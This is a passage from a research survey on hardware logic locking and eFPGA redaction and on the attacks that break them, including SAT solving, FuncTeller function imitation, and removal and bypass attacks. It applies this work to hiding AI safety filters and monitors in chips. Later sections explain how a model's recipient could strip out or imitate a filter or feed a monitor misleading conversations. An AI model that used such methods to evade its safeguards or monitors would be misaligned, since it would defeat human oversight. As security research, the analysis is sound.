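Beerel and colleagues warn that their proof does not show redaction to be secure. An eFPGA resembles a universal circuit, with the bitstream as its program bits, but their proof uses a different model of a circuit. Masserova and colleagues point out more specifically that a fabric with s logic blocks cannot act as every circuit with s gates. The fabric is itself a circuit whose size is proportional to s, which is smaller than Valiant's lower bound allows for a universal circuit. Physically, the channels between logic blocks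 hold a fixed number of wires, so some circuits with few enough gates still cannot be routed.

A large enough fabric works. In one construction by Masserova and colleagues, the designer lists the circuit's inputs and gates so that each gate comes after those that feed it, and gives every item its own row and column. A signal from gate x to gate y travels along x's column to y's row, then along that row to y. If each gate has at most two inputs and feeds at most two others, each row and column carries at most two signals, so two wires per channel are enough.

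For a circuit with n inputs and s gates, this construction takes (n + s)² logic blocks. The half adder, which fits in two lookup tables, would need 16 blocks, and a circuit with a total of 1,000 inputs and gates would need a million. Wider channels reduce the number of blocks. In tests on synthetic circuits, the construction was more energy-efficient than manufacturing Valiant's circuit directly, though Masserova and colleagues call the overhead "non-trivial".

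The proof works because the foundry would receive the same design for any circuit of that size. Kamali et al. and Das et al. trimmed their fabrics to fit the hidden logic, so the layout depends on that logic and the proof does not apply. Such fabrics may still be hard to attack.

### Attacks on universal circuits

Abideen, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis of Universal Circuits as a Mechanism for Hardware Obfuscation*, tested the idea on eight small benchmark circuits and a larger one that combines several of them. They first "unrolled" each circuit, replacing ten clock cycles with ten copies of the logic in a row, because many attack tools cannot handle circuits with memory. The smallest circuit, s27, grew from 46 to 2,071 square micrometres and had 244 key bits. The largest grew 222-fold, from 4,187 to 927,558 square micrometres, and had almost 80,000 key bits. Some of this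 growth comes from the unrolling rather than the universal circuit.

Abideen and colleagues ran six attacks that use a working chip, with a limit of 48 hours each. They broke only the circuit s27, typically in about two minutes. It has eight cells, and an attacker who could set and read its three stored bits would need only 128 queries to learn its function anyway. Across all the circuits, one attack that uses a working chip got 49% to 54% of the key bits right, and another that works without one got 48% to 50%, compared with 50% for guessing.

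These rates show that the attacks revealed almost nothing about the key, but not that the function is safe. A universal circuit usually has many settings that produce the same behaviour, so an attacker could reproduce the function exactly with a key that matches the original on only half its bits. Abideen and colleagues did not measure how closely the recovered keys reproduced the function. They also rated universal circuits as more secure than eFPGA redaction without running the same attacks on both.

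### What the proofs assume about the chip

| Result | Access to a working chip | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| OneChaff without queries (Chhotaray and Shrimpton) | None | The attacker is very unlikely to recover the exact function, unless it is easy to guess |
| OneChaff with queries (Chhotaray and Shrimpton) | A limited number of chosen inputs, fewer than 64 in the example above | The same, unless the function is simple |
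| Indistinguishability of universal circuits (Beerel and colleagues) | None | The locked design reveals only the circuit's size |
| Simulation security of universal circuits (Beerel and colleagues; Masserova and colleagues) | Chosen inputs | The locked design adds nothing to what the queries and the circuit's size reveal |

All of these proofs assume that an attacker can observe only the working chip's inputs and outputs, and that the foundry builds the chip as instructed. A dishonest foundry could add a hidden circuit that outputs the key once the design house has loaded it.

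Engels, Hoffmann and Paar argued in 2019 that the sealed-box assumption is unrealistic, since an attacker can probe a chip's registers and read the key directly. Beerel and colleagues reply that protection against probing is a separate problem that engineers can solve in another layer, and that standard definitions of encryption also leave out physical attacks. This division is reasonable when the foundry is the main adversary, but the secrecy of a safety filter would depend heavily on that physical protection.

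The definitions also don't count removing a hidden component as a successful attack. A recipient who replaced a hidden filter with a circuit that allows everything would lose the function-recovery game.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Even a filter that nobody could read or remove might miss harmful requests. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. They acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, so the result rules out a guarantee that such filters work for every model, but it does not show that filters fail on the models people use.

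## Attack experiments: recovering redacted logic from a working chip

No one has proved an ordinary eFPGA fabric secure, so the evidence for its security comes from attempts to break it. Most attempts have tried to recover the bitstream, and they have usually succeeded on small fabrics and failed on larger ones. An attack published in 2023 instead used only the hidden logic's inputs and outputs to build an imitation of it. The imitation was close for most circuits but no better than guessing for a few.

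### What the attacker can reach

In these experiments, the attacker has the netlist, a working chip and direct access to the fabric through scan chains, which chip makers add for factory testing. A scan chain links a chip's flip-flops into one long shift register. A tester shifts in values, runs the chip for one clock cycle and shifts out the results. An attacker who can do the same can start every query from a known state, and so doesn't have to deal with the circuit's memory. The attacker can also query the fabric separately from the rest of the chip. Muscari Tomajoli and colleagues describe this level of access as the typical threat model for recent work on redaction.

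The attacker in these experiments cannot read the bitstream. *FuncTeller* (Han, Shayan and colleagues, 2023), the study behind the input-output attack, lets the attacker probe signals inside the chip as an alternative to scan access, but assumes that existing protections keep the bitstream safe. Because the tests give the attacker access to internal signals but not to the bitstream, a fabric that fails them might be safe in a chip whose scan chain is properly closed, and a fabric that passes might still be broken by someone who can read the bitstream.

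### How queries eliminate wrong keys

The SAT attack is named after satisfiability solvers, programs that search for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The solver looks for an input on which two candidate keys (bitstreams, in redaction) would make the circuit give different outputs. The attacker applies that input to the working chip, and the chip's output rules out at least one of the two keys, along with every other key that would give a different output. The process repeats until the solver can find no such input. The remaining keys all make the circuit behave identically, so the attacker can use any of them.

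Suppose a wire passes through two XOR gates in a row, each controlled by one key bit, and the design house has chosen the key 00. An attacker sets the wire to 0 and sees 0 come out. That rules out 01 and 10, which would have flipped the signal once. The key 11 flips it twice, which has no effect, so no query can distinguish 11 from 00.

How quickly queries eliminate candidate keys depends heavily on the circuit. In *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis*, Thornton (2026) counted exactly how many keys remained possible after each query. One test used an adder with 24 key bits, or about 16.8 million possible keys, locked in three different ways. The queries were random, whereas a SAT solver would have picked useful ones.

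Under a scheme that makes the key bits interfere with one another, the number of possible keys fell to 131,072 after one query and 48 after three. Eight queries left a single key. With key gates in random places, the number stopped falling at 8,192 because all of those keys produce the same circuit, so 13 of the 24 key bits protected nothing. Under the third scheme, which belongs to the same family as SARLock and Anti-SAT, each query eliminated exactly one key for 300 queries.

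Queries also vary in how many keys they eliminate. On seven of eight published benchmarks with 32-bit keys, Thornton found that a typical random query eliminated at least 87% of a sample of keys. On the eighth, it eliminated 19%, and half of the inputs eliminated none. Key length is therefore a poor predictor of how many keys a query will eliminate. However, Thornton's method does not handle circuits with feedback loops, and eFPGA fabrics contain many.

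### Why loops in the wiring get in the way

*Not All Fabrics Are Created Equal* explains that a fabric's wiring allows feedback loops, which can make a circuit unstable, so the software that generates a real bitstream avoids them. But the attacker doesn't know the real bitstream and has to write a formula that describes every possible one, including those with loops.

A SAT solver requires each wire to have one definite value. An inverter that feeds its own input has none, since a 0 at the input produces a 1 at the output, which then becomes the input. Two inverters in a ring have two stable states, and the solver may assign either. When candidate keys contain loops like these, the solver can return the same query repeatedly without eliminating any keys.

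One earlier remedy adds conditions that forbid loops, but the loops in a fabric are so intertwined that at least one survives. Another rules out the troublesome keys, but the computation required grows exponentially with key length. *Not All Fabrics Are Created Equal* uses a third, IcySAT, which "unrolls" the circuit by replacing the loops with a series of copies of the circuit, in which each feedback wire leads to the next copy. This works, but the formula becomes very large. A 4×4 fabric with 4,227 gates needed 64 copies and a formula of 1.4 million clauses.

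### Recovering the bitstream

That study attacked all 105 of its fabrics, with a two-day limit for each. The standard attack recovered the bitstreams of 9 of the 35 fabrics sized 4×4, one sized 5×5 and none sized 6×6. The successful attacks took from under two minutes to seven hours.

Much of the fabrics' resistance came from the large number of copies used in the standard attack. That number allows for a worst case in which a signal runs through every broken loop in turn, which the researchers expected to be rare in a fabric. They tried again with 10, 20 and 30 copies instead of the usual 54 to 164, and checked that each recovered bitstream reproduced the original function exactly. This broke 34 of the 35 4×4 fabrics, and using 40 copies broke the last one. One fabric that the standard attack had failed to break in two days took 45 seconds. The attack with fewer copies also broke at least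 15 of the 5×5 fabrics.

*Not All Fabrics Are Created Equal* reports the less computationally demanding variant of the attack only for 4×4 and 5×5 fabrics, so its finding that no 6×6 fabric was broken comes from the more demanding attack. Every 6×6 fabric also passed the later 48-hour screening by Collini and colleagues.

Attack times generally rose with the length of the bitstream, but with so many exceptions that length was a poor guide to security. One 4×4 fabric with a 1,066-bit bitstream took seven hours to break, while another with 1,125 bits took 34 minutes. The less demanding attack broke a 4×4 fabric with more than 5,000 bits in about eight hours but failed at all three settings against a 5×5 fabric with about 3,000 bits.

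The researchers suggest that the number of gates in the unrolled circuit is a better guide, and that it may explain the gap between the first two fabrics. But the formulas for those two differ in size by only about 5%, which can hardly account for a twelvefold difference in time. Designers can't yet judge a fabric's security from any single number.

They had more success in tracing where the difficulty comes from, which was more the wiring between blocks than the width of the lookup tables. Putting more tables in each block complicates the wiring, which raised the number of copies that the standard attack needed. Wider tables made the formula harder to solve but had little effect on the number of copies.

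Rezaei, Afsharmazayejani and Maynard soon improved on the attack in *Evaluating the Security of eFPGA-based Redaction Algorithms* (2022) by combining unrolling with the older approach of breaking loops. They report that their method, Break & Unroll, recovered the bitstreams of the leading redaction schemes of the time "in a relatively short time", despite long keys and loops that earlier methods could not resolve. They conclude that a secure fabric would need an exponential number of such loops, and that designers do not yet have a systematic way to create them. Han and colleagues object that Break & Unroll uses information about the fabric, such as how many lookup tables are in use, that an attacker with only input-output access would not have.

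### Fabrics designed to resist the SAT attack

Newer designs try to make the attacker's formula harder to write or solve. In *NuRedact*, Das and colleagues used the same type of attack on ten of their irregular fabrics. They recovered the bitstreams of two, which both held small adders. On the other eight, the attack ran out of time or memory. The bitstream's length had little to do with the outcome, as five of the ten fabrics show.

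| Hidden module | Bitstream (bits) | Copies of the circuit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | 861 | 303 | Not recovered |
| Half-adder array | 915 | 98 | Recovered in 2.3 hours |
| Full-adder array | 937 | 254 | Recovered in 11.3 hours |
| Processor load/store unit | 937 | 254 | Not recovered |
| Processor control unit | 8,215 | 434 | Not recovered |

The full-adder array and the load/store unit appear to sit in identical fabrics, since their area, bitstream length and number of copies all match, yet the attack recovered only one of them. This suggests that the hidden circuit can also affect whether the attack succeeds, contrary to the earlier small test by Bhandari and colleagues.

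Das and colleagues conclude that irregular fabrics with five or more tiles offer practical resistance, which may be too confident. They ran the attacks on a desktop-class machine with 32 gigabytes of memory, an eighth of what each attack had in the 2021 experiments, and they do not report trying the reduced number of copies that had broken many fabrics in those experiments. They also tested only SAT-type attacks because, they say, eFPGA redaction resists other kinds. But their own survey of earlier work lists two other threats, FuncTeller and a machine-learning attack called MANTIS, which approximates the bitstream from observed inputs and outputs.

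*A TRAP for SAT* (Fowler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) studies a more radical design, a fabric without lookup tables whose bitstream turns individual transistors on or off to form gates. A wrong bitstream in this fabric may produce an arrangement of transistors that performs no logic function at all, rather than the wrong function it would produce in an ordinary fabric.

In an ordinary gate, signals travel in a known direction and the output always has a voltage. A transistor used as a switch can pass a signal either way, and when it is off, the wire beyond it may have no source of voltage. Unless the formula includes these facts, a SAT solver can return solutions that no physical circuit could carry out. Fowler and colleagues added variables for the direction of each signal and for whether each wire has a source. The attack then ran, but the added complexity meant it could break only the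 most trivial designs.

This is good evidence that transistor-level fabrics resist the SAT attack. It is much weaker evidence that they hide a function, because Fowler and colleagues also assume that an attacker can set the fabric's inputs and read its outputs directly, which is all the access FuncTeller requires.

### Imitating the function without the bitstream

FuncTeller, a program by Han and colleagues, sends inputs to the hidden block, records the outputs, and builds a new circuit that produces similar outputs. It doesn't have to describe the inside of the fabric, so loops and long bitstreams do not slow it down.

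The IBEX processor has 1,386 inputs in these tests, far too many for an attacker to try every combination. FuncTeller relies on the tendency of input combinations that turn an output on to lie close together in practical circuits. For example, if an output is 1 whenever inputs A and B are both 1, then C makes no difference, and the combinations 110 and 111 form a group. Design software merges such groups to save gates. When FuncTeller finds a combination that gives 1, it uses a limited number of queries to estimate which bits matter, then looks for the next group nearby. In IBEX, every group either overlapped another group for the same output or lay within two bit flips of one.

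Han and colleagues used two measures. Accuracy is the share of random inputs for which an output bit is correct, averaged over all outputs. The stricter measure is the share of outputs that match the original on every input, and they used commercial verification software to check for these matches.

| Circuit | Inputs | Gates | Accuracy | Outputs exactly right | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
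| c432 (benchmark) | 36 | 160 | 99.9% | 28.6% | 0.1 |
| c1355 (error correction) | 41 | 546 | 50.8% | 0% | 1.0 |
| c7552 (benchmark) | 207 | 3,512 | 86.7% | 53.3% | 1.3 |
| MIPS processor | 466 | 3,902 | 95.5% | 63.4% | 1.8 |
| IBEX processor | 1,386 | 18,087 | 91.0% | 16.5% | 72.9 |
| GPS circuit | 9,707 | 213,125 | 68.9% | 25.4% | 44.4 |

FuncTeller averaged 84.7% accuracy across the ten circuits compared. On IBEX, it reached 81% under a half-hour time limit and 88.5% under a ten-hour limit, so most of its progress came early. The best earlier method had reached 57% on IBEX.

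At 91% accuracy, the imitation is still well short of a working processor. IBEX has 1,385 outputs, so the imitation gets about 125 of them wrong on an average random input. Only 228 outputs are exactly right, and even that count may overstate the attack's success. Han and colleagues mention that 117 of IBEX's outputs never change. Constant outputs take almost no effort to recover, and they could make up about half of the exact matches.

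The strict measure can understate an attack's success. It counts an output as a failure even if the output is wrong on only one input in a million, an error many users would never notice. For c432, fewer than a third of the outputs are correct on every input, yet the imitation almost always gives the correct answer.

Which measure matters depends on what the hidden logic is for. Han and colleagues tested this with an image-blurring circuit that contains eighteen 16-bit adders. When they replaced the adders with random numbers, the picture was unrecognisable, but when they used FuncTeller's imitations, it looked similar to the original. Small errors matter less in a blurred picture than in a processor, which may crash if it miscalculates a memory address.

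FuncTeller did even better on 32 circuits from a 2021 hacking competition whose organisers had used eFPGA redaction. Its accuracy was above 95% on all of them and rounded to 100% on eight. These circuits have 50 to 294 inputs, so they are closer in size to the modules that designers can practically redact than IBEX or the GPS circuit is. The main tests treated those two designs as if they were entirely hidden.

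Most of these tests queried software simulations. Han and colleagues also ran seven of the smaller circuits on FPGA boards, where the attack achieved similar accuracy but took roughly twice as long. IBEX and the GPS circuit were too large for the boards. None of the tests used a manufactured chip with a redacted block.

### Functions that resist imitation

FuncTeller failed on c1355, the error-correcting circuit, even though c1355 has only 546 gates. The circuit's outputs behave like a parity check, which gives 1 when the number of 1s among its inputs is odd. Flipping any one of those inputs flips the output, so an input pattern that gives 1 has no neighbours that also give 1. FuncTeller therefore has no groups of such patterns to find, and the result of one query doesn't help it predict the result of the next.

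That protects c1355 from this method but not necessarily from others. If an attacker suspects that an output is a plain parity check on some of 32 inputs, 33 queries are enough to work out which ones. One query sets every input to 0, and there is one more for each input, with only that input set to 1. The earlier method that FuncTeller beat on every other circuit reached 61% on c1355.

The other failure was on an AES encryption circuit with an unknown key. After up to 24 hours on each output, accuracy was 49.99%, no better than chance. This circuit's resistance has a deeper basis, because cryptographers designed AES so that its outputs look random to anyone without the key. Learning AES from queries would be a major break of the cipher.

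Han and colleagues suggest that designers could redact logic that resembles AES or c1355, but warn that this might increase the size of the hardware exponentially. Designers seldom have that choice, because they usually need to hide ordinary control logic or arithmetic. A safety filter is also poorly suited to this approach, because it should treat similar requests alike, and that regularity makes a function easier to learn.

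A filter that rarely blocks anything has another problem. FuncTeller treats an output as a constant 0 if a set number of random queries all return 0. If 1 means "block" and almost no random input triggers it, FuncTeller's imitation of the filter will never block anything, which is what the recipient wants.

### Closing the scan chain

Both kinds of attack become harder if the attacker can't use the scan chain. Designers have tried to restrict access to it for years, but Han and colleagues list many protections that later attacks broke. These protections included scrambling the data in the chain, controlling access with AES, and locking the chain with a key.

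One defense they consider unbroken is DisORC, short for "dishonest oracle". When someone turns on scan access, a chip with DisORC corrupts its own function, so an attacker collects wrong outputs. Han and colleagues doubt that the outputs are wrong enough. For one benchmark circuit, DisORC's designers reported that a random wrong key changed 11.3% of the output bits. The ideal is 50%, where the outputs would carry no information. An attacker who only needs an approximate copy could still learn from outputs that are 89% correct. Han and colleagues did not report testing this argument by running FuncTeller against a chip with DisORC.

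Closing the scan chain would protect a safety filter less than it would protect a chip design from theft. If a chip contained a complete filter, a recipient could query it just by using the model, because the filter's inputs would be the requests and answers, and its decision would be visible whenever it blocked something. Scan protection would be more useful if the fabric held only a small piece of internal logic, because the recipient would then have to infer how that logic behaves from its effect on the rest of the system.

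## Removal experiments: cutting out a protective block, and the case of a safety filter

Attackers can defeat hidden logic without recovering it. After the SAT attack, designers added new locks to their chips, and attackers found they could remove some of these locks without learning the key. Someone who wants to use a model without its safety filter also aims to remove a protective block.

### Locks beside a complete circuit

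SARLock and Anti-SAT, two locks from 2016, each produce a "flip" signal. An XOR gate inverts the value of a wire in the original circuit when this signal is 1. The signal is always 0 with the right key, and is 1 for very few inputs with a wrong key. Xie and Srivastava (2017) prove in *Anti-SAT* that the number of queries a SAT attack needs grows exponentially with the length of the key.

But neither lock changes the circuit it protects. If F is the original function, a circuit locked with SARLock computes F XOR flip, so an attacker only has to find the flip signal and hold it at 0 to recover F.

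Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues (2017), in *Removal Attacks on Logic Locking and Camouflaging Techniques*, found it in Anti-SAT from the netlist alone, without a working chip. Their method looks at how often each wire carries a 1. They define a wire's skew as the probability that it carries a 1, minus one half, so a wire that is 1 half the time has no skew. Inside Anti-SAT, two sub-blocks receive the same inputs but different keys, and an AND gate combines their outputs into the flip signal. One sub-block is typically a large AND gate and the other its opposite, a NAND gate. With n inputs, their skews differ by

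1 − 2 × 0.5^n

For 16 inputs, the difference is about 0.99997, close to the maximum of 1. Hardly any other gate in a circuit has two inputs that differ so much.

On 16 of 17 test circuits with 16-input blocks, this measure identified only the correct gate. On the other circuit it identified three, and the attackers ruled out the two false ones by checking which gates depend on enough key bits. Most runs took less than a minute, and the largest circuit, with more than 200,000 gates, took under an hour and a half. Longer keys made the block easier to find because they push the difference closer to 1.

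A designer could reduce the skew by choosing sub-blocks that output 1 more often, but that weakens the lock against the SAT attack. For a 16-input block, the guaranteed minimum number of queries is 65,536 if a sub-block outputs 1 for only one input combination, but about four if it outputs 1 for half of them.

Xie and Srivastava had anticipated removal and proposed extra key gates to disguise the block and obscure its boundary. Yasin and colleagues also located the disguised block, this time using a working chip. Their method ranked the right gate first on all 18 circuits they tried, although six runs reached the one-hour limit with 10 to 938 candidates remaining.

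Building the lock from stronger parts does not help if an attacker can still separate it from the circuit. One older scheme used AES to generate the signals that unlock a circuit. In *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography*, Aksoy, Munir and Akleylek (2026) could recognise the cipher in the netlist because its logic depends only on the key and not on the circuit's ordinary inputs. Removing the cipher left 128 unknown constant bits, which the SAT attack could recover without breaking AES.

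### Correcting a lock's errors

Xu and Shakya (2017) left the lock in place and corrected its errors instead. Under a wrong key, a circuit with SARLock or the standard form of Anti-SAT gives the wrong output for just one input combination. Their bypass attack loads an arbitrary key, finds that combination with a SAT solver and a working chip, and adds a small circuit that inverts the output whenever the combination appears. For a circuit with 64 inputs and one affected output, the added circuit has 128 gates. The search took less than two seconds on every benchmark. On two circuits with many gates and few inputs, the modified circuit was about 1% larger and slower than the original.

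Bypassing a lock also gets easier as its resistance to the SAT attack increases, because a lock that causes fewer errors needs fewer corrections. Designers can instead connect Anti-SAT to random internal wires. Xu and Shakya found that bypassing this version meant correcting more than 50,000 input combinations for some keys, but the SAT attack broke it much more easily.

### Taking away part of the function

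The next generation of locks was designed so that removing them would leave a faulty circuit. *Provably-Secure Logic Locking* (Yasin, Sengupta and colleagues, 2017) describes stripped-functionality logic locking (SFLL), which alters the original circuit so that it gives wrong outputs for certain inputs. A separate restore unit corrects these errors when someone loads the right key.

In the simplest version, the key is the input combination that the designer chose to corrupt. For example, a three-input circuit with the key 110 is altered to give the wrong output for 110 and the right one for the other seven combinations. The restore unit inverts the output whenever the input equals the loaded key, so loading 110 corrects the error. Loading 011 instead leaves the error at 110 and adds another at 011. An attacker who cuts out the restore unit gets a circuit that is still wrong for 110.

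Yasin and colleagues built an ARM Cortex-M0 processor with this kind of lock, and report that locking large designs adds 8% in area, 5% in power and 0.5% in delay. These overheads are far smaller than those of most of the eFPGA redaction described earlier, because the lock removes very little of the function.

A more general version, SFLL-HD, corrupts every input combination that differs from the key in exactly h bits. Larger values of h, up to half the key length, corrupt more inputs, but they also make it easier for a SAT attack to hit one of them. The published formulas give these figures for a circuit with 64 inputs and a 64-bit key:

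| h | Inputs still wrong after removal | Proven resistance to the SAT attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 18 quintillion | 64 bits |
| 8 | About 1 in 4 billion | 31 bits |
| 32 | About 1 in 10 | 3 bits |

With b bits of resistance, an attacker who makes q queries succeeds with a probability of at most q/2^b, so three bits provide almost no protection. When b is very large, removing the protective block leaves a circuit that is wrong so rarely that many users would never notice.

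Yasin and colleagues count a removal attack as a failure if the recovered circuit is wrong for even one input. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) counts the attack as a success if it restores "useful functionality", which is more relevant to someone who wants to use the circuit. Rare errors can still matter if they fall on important inputs. Another version, SFLL-flex, lets the designer choose which inputs to corrupt, such as a range of protected memory addresses in a processor.

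### How attackers broke stripped-functionality locking

Removing the restore unit no longer worked, so attackers looked for traces of the corrupted inputs in the remaining circuit. The designer has to build the chosen combination into the altered circuit, so its gates depend on the key. Sirone and Subramanyan's FALL attack, described in *Functional Analysis Attacks on Logic Locking* (2018), works backwards from those gates to the key. It broke 65 of 80 circuits locked with SFLL-HD or its predecessor, TTLock. For 58 of the 65, it produced only one candidate key, so an attacker would not need a working chip to choose between candidates.

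*GNNUnlock* (2020) reports that FALL recovered no keys from 192 designs in which h was half the key length. That setting leaves the most errors after removal but offers almost no proven resistance to the SAT attack. *GNNUnlock* proposes a more general method that uses a neural network to recognise the lock's gates in the netlist.

Comparing the outputs for similar inputs can also reveal a corrupted one. In circuits with many inputs, changing one input bit usually leaves a given output unchanged. If a designer inverts the output for a single input combination, it will differ from the output for almost every combination one bit away. Sweeney, Heule and Pileggi (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Locked Circuits*, search for such outliers. For some circuits, they also show how to choose a combination that does not stand out, but they do not consider the result a viable lock because it causes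 too few errors.

One variant of SFLL resisted attack for longer. In a three-month competition, more than 40 people on 18 teams failed to break it. Han, Yasin and Rajendran (2021), in *Does logic locking work with EDA tools?*, then broke it in seconds, along with the other versions of SFLL. Two of the three researchers had helped to design SFLL. They blame the commercial software that turns designs into gates, which minimises area, power and delay without regard to secrecy and so exposes the corrupted inputs. They describe a property that would protect a circuit from this kind of analysis, but none of the commonly used test circuits has it with a key of reasonable length.

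*Breaking CAS-Lock and Its Variants by Exploiting Structural Traces* (Sengupta, Limaye and Sinanoglu, 2021) compares how several attacks perform against four locks. One is CAS-Lock, a relative of Anti-SAT that causes more errors when the key is wrong.

| Attack | SARLock | Anti-SAT | SFLL-HD | CAS-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Removal | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
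| FALL | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| GNNUnlock | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Sengupta and colleagues | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |

Each of the four locks is vulnerable to at least one attack, but no single attack defeats all four. Sengupta and colleagues found and disabled CAS-Lock's flip signal in 14 of 15 circuits, and recovered the key in all 15 by another method.

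Saha, Nabeel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking*, examined a 2025 SFLL-style lock that adds an encoding stage to the circuit. When that stage is part of the chip, they could recover the encoding exactly from the netlist of every circuit they tested. Aksoy and colleagues propose combining stripped functionality with a lightweight cipher and using lookup tables to hide the connections between them. They report that this combination resists their own removal attack and several published ones, although SFLL also resisted every known attack when it was new.

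Redaction should avoid the weakness that undid SFLL, because the secret is in the bitstream and the visible gates do not have to encode it. Redaction also removes a whole module instead of a few input combinations. SFLL could remove a whole module only with a table listing the output for every possible input, which Yasin and colleagues dismiss as prohibitively large. A fabric can hold the module's logic much more compactly. Redaction is therefore better than the locks in these experiments at making a chip useless without its hidden part.

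### From locks to safety filters

None of these experiments involved an AI model, so they apply to a safety filter only by analogy. The analogy is imperfect because the recipient wants to remove the filter, not learn its logic.

A design house protects a circuit by withholding the secret bitstream, but a filter cannot check anything while its fabric is blank, so the developer would have to load the bitstream in a form that the recipient cannot read. The recipient then has the input-output access that FuncTeller needed.

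Secrecy makes it harder for the recipient to imitate the filter or predict what it will block, but it does not stop them from leaving the filter out.

An output filter has much the same position in a system as the flip signal in a chip. If the filter never blocks an answer, the user receives the model's answers unchanged, just as a SARLock circuit computes F when the signal stays at 0. *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026) warns that a lock can withstand advanced solvers and still be easy to defeat because an attacker can separate it from the circuit. The attackers in the chip experiments had to search thousands of gates for the right signal, but the recipient of an open-weight model already knows which component is the filter.

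The netlist experiments do not capture how hard it is to change a physical chip. An attacker who cuts a lock out of a netlist still has to manufacture the new circuit, and an ordinary customer cannot rewire a finished chip. A filter on a chip would have the same protection if the model could run only on that chip. But open weights run on any computer with enough memory and processing power, so the recipient can avoid the filter by running the model on other hardware.

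### What would fit in a fabric

Published filter models are far too large to fit into a fabric. In October 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, that label content according to a written policy. Microsoft's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page gives their sizes as 21 billion and 117 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, the smaller one would take up 84 billion bits, more than three million times the length of the longest bitstream in *Not All Fabrics Are Created Equal* (25,305 bits).

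Even OpenFPGA's fabric of 160,000 lookup tables would be too small for the filter. If each table had six inputs, the tables would hold about 10 million bits in total, and the filter is about 8,000 times that size.

If redaction hid only a small part of such a filter, like the rule that turns its score into a decision to block, the weights would have to stay in ordinary memory or rely on some other protection. Hiding the weights of a published filter like gpt-oss-safeguard would be pointless. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) explains that the models apply a policy that the user provides, so a developer could keep the policy secret even though the weights are public. A policy of a few hundred words might fit in one of the larger fabrics. But the filter has to read the policy while running in memory that the recipient controls.

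### A separate output filter

Even if these limits did not apply and a developer could put an entire filter in a fabric that no recipient could read, a recipient could still run the main model without the filter and lose nothing.

Secrecy would still protect the filter's contents. That could matter if the filter stored dangerous information in order to recognise it, or if a competitor wanted to copy the filter. It could also matter if the developer used the same filter on its own servers, where users cannot remove it but may try to evade it. But distributing the filter in chips would make evasion easier to practise, because each recipient could test as many requests as they liked without risking their account.

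Keeping the filter's exact rules hidden from outsiders would also help those who choose to keep the filter. For example, a company that runs an open model for its customers controls the machine, while the people it wants to restrain do not. A hidden filter could be useful there, although ordinary software on the company's server would hide it from customers just as well.

### A monitor that reports to someone outside

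A monitor that reports a model's behaviour to its developer needs a connection to the developer, and open-weight models normally have none. OpenAI states that it does not receive data people send to gpt-oss models they host themselves, unless they choose to share it. Even if a developer added a hidden monitor, the recipient could disconnect it, block its messages or run the model on another machine.

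A monitor is even easier to leave out than a filter because it does not affect the model's answers. But its decisions are easier to keep secret because it does not block anything. If its reports are encrypted, the model's recipient may learn only when the monitor sends them, which gives an imitator far less information than FuncTeller had.

Secrecy could also make the reports trustworthy, because if the hidden logic held a signing key, the recipient could not forge a report that all was well. They might still show the monitor harmless conversations while running the real ones elsewhere, which would produce reports with genuine signatures but misleading contents. The developer could learn something from missing reports only if it knew that the recipient was running the model, and could respond only if it had something to withhold, but someone who has downloaded the complete weights needs nothing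 more from the developer.

### A hidden part that the model needs

A developer could instead hide a part that the model needs to give good answers. Leaving that part out would then make the answers worse, just as leaving out the memory signal impairs PicoSoC. Hiding such a part is the closest match to redaction as chip designers use it.

A hidden part that the model needs for every answer would also help with harmful ones, unless it examined each request and stopped helping when it found a problem. The recipient could not cut out this check and keep the help, because both would be inside the same unreadable fabric. They could still try to imitate only the help. Harmless use of the model would show them what the hidden part receives and returns, and nothing in those examples would cause an imitation built from them to include the check.

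SFLL suggests how difficult it is to prevent this. If a model rarely needs its hidden part, an attacker can seldom observe that part at work but also loses little by removing it. A language model that gave a bad answer to one request in four billion would be as useful as before. If the model needs the hidden part for every answer, removing it would do serious damage, but every answer also gives the attacker another example of what the part does. The formulas for SFLL do not apply to neural networks, and having many examples does not always make a function easy to learn. FuncTeller, for example, made no progress with AES. The hidden part of a language model would have to be similarly hard to imitate and still do something useful for the model.

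Secrecy matters most in this arrangement, because anyone who learned the hidden function could rebuild it without the check. Deleting a capability from the model would leave no hidden function to rebuild, but legitimate users would lose the capability too.

The recipient of an open-weight model can also remove part of it and fine-tune the rest until it works without the missing part. They would need to know what a good answer looks like, but not what the missing part did. Chip attackers lack this option. An attacker who cuts the restore unit out of an SFLL circuit is left with a fixed circuit and has to work out which outputs are wrong.

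## Experiments on hiding part of a neural network in hardware

The groups that have hidden part of a neural network in hardware did so to prevent theft, and none of them tested whether a safeguard remains in effect. Their experiments still provide evidence on whether a designer can make a network depend on a hidden part and whether an attacker can retrain the network to work without it.

### Redacting an accelerator's controllers

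In *REDACTOR*, Baddour, Hedayatipour and Rezaei applied eFPGA redaction to a publicly available accelerator for convolutional networks, which are mostly used to recognise images. The accelerator has many small processing elements that multiply and add, and controllers that supply them with the right numbers at the right time. The researchers redacted four of these controllers in turn, trying both ordinary four-input lookup tables and "fracturable" ones, which can also work as several smaller tables.

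| Redacted controller | Lookup tables | Bitstream (bits) | Added area | Added delay | Time to recover the bitstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading of weights from memory | Ordinary | 614 | 33% | 27% | 99 seconds |
| Loading of weights from memory | Fracturable | 458 | 30% | 24.5% | 7 seconds |
| Data flow between processing elements | Ordinary | 440 | 192% | 2% | 51 seconds |
| Data flow between processing elements | Fracturable | 256 | 107% | 1.6% | 0.26 seconds |
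| Convolution | Ordinary | 1,160 | 145% | 23% | Not recovered in 6 hours |
| Convolution | Fracturable | 1,059 | 154% | 23.6% | 81 seconds |
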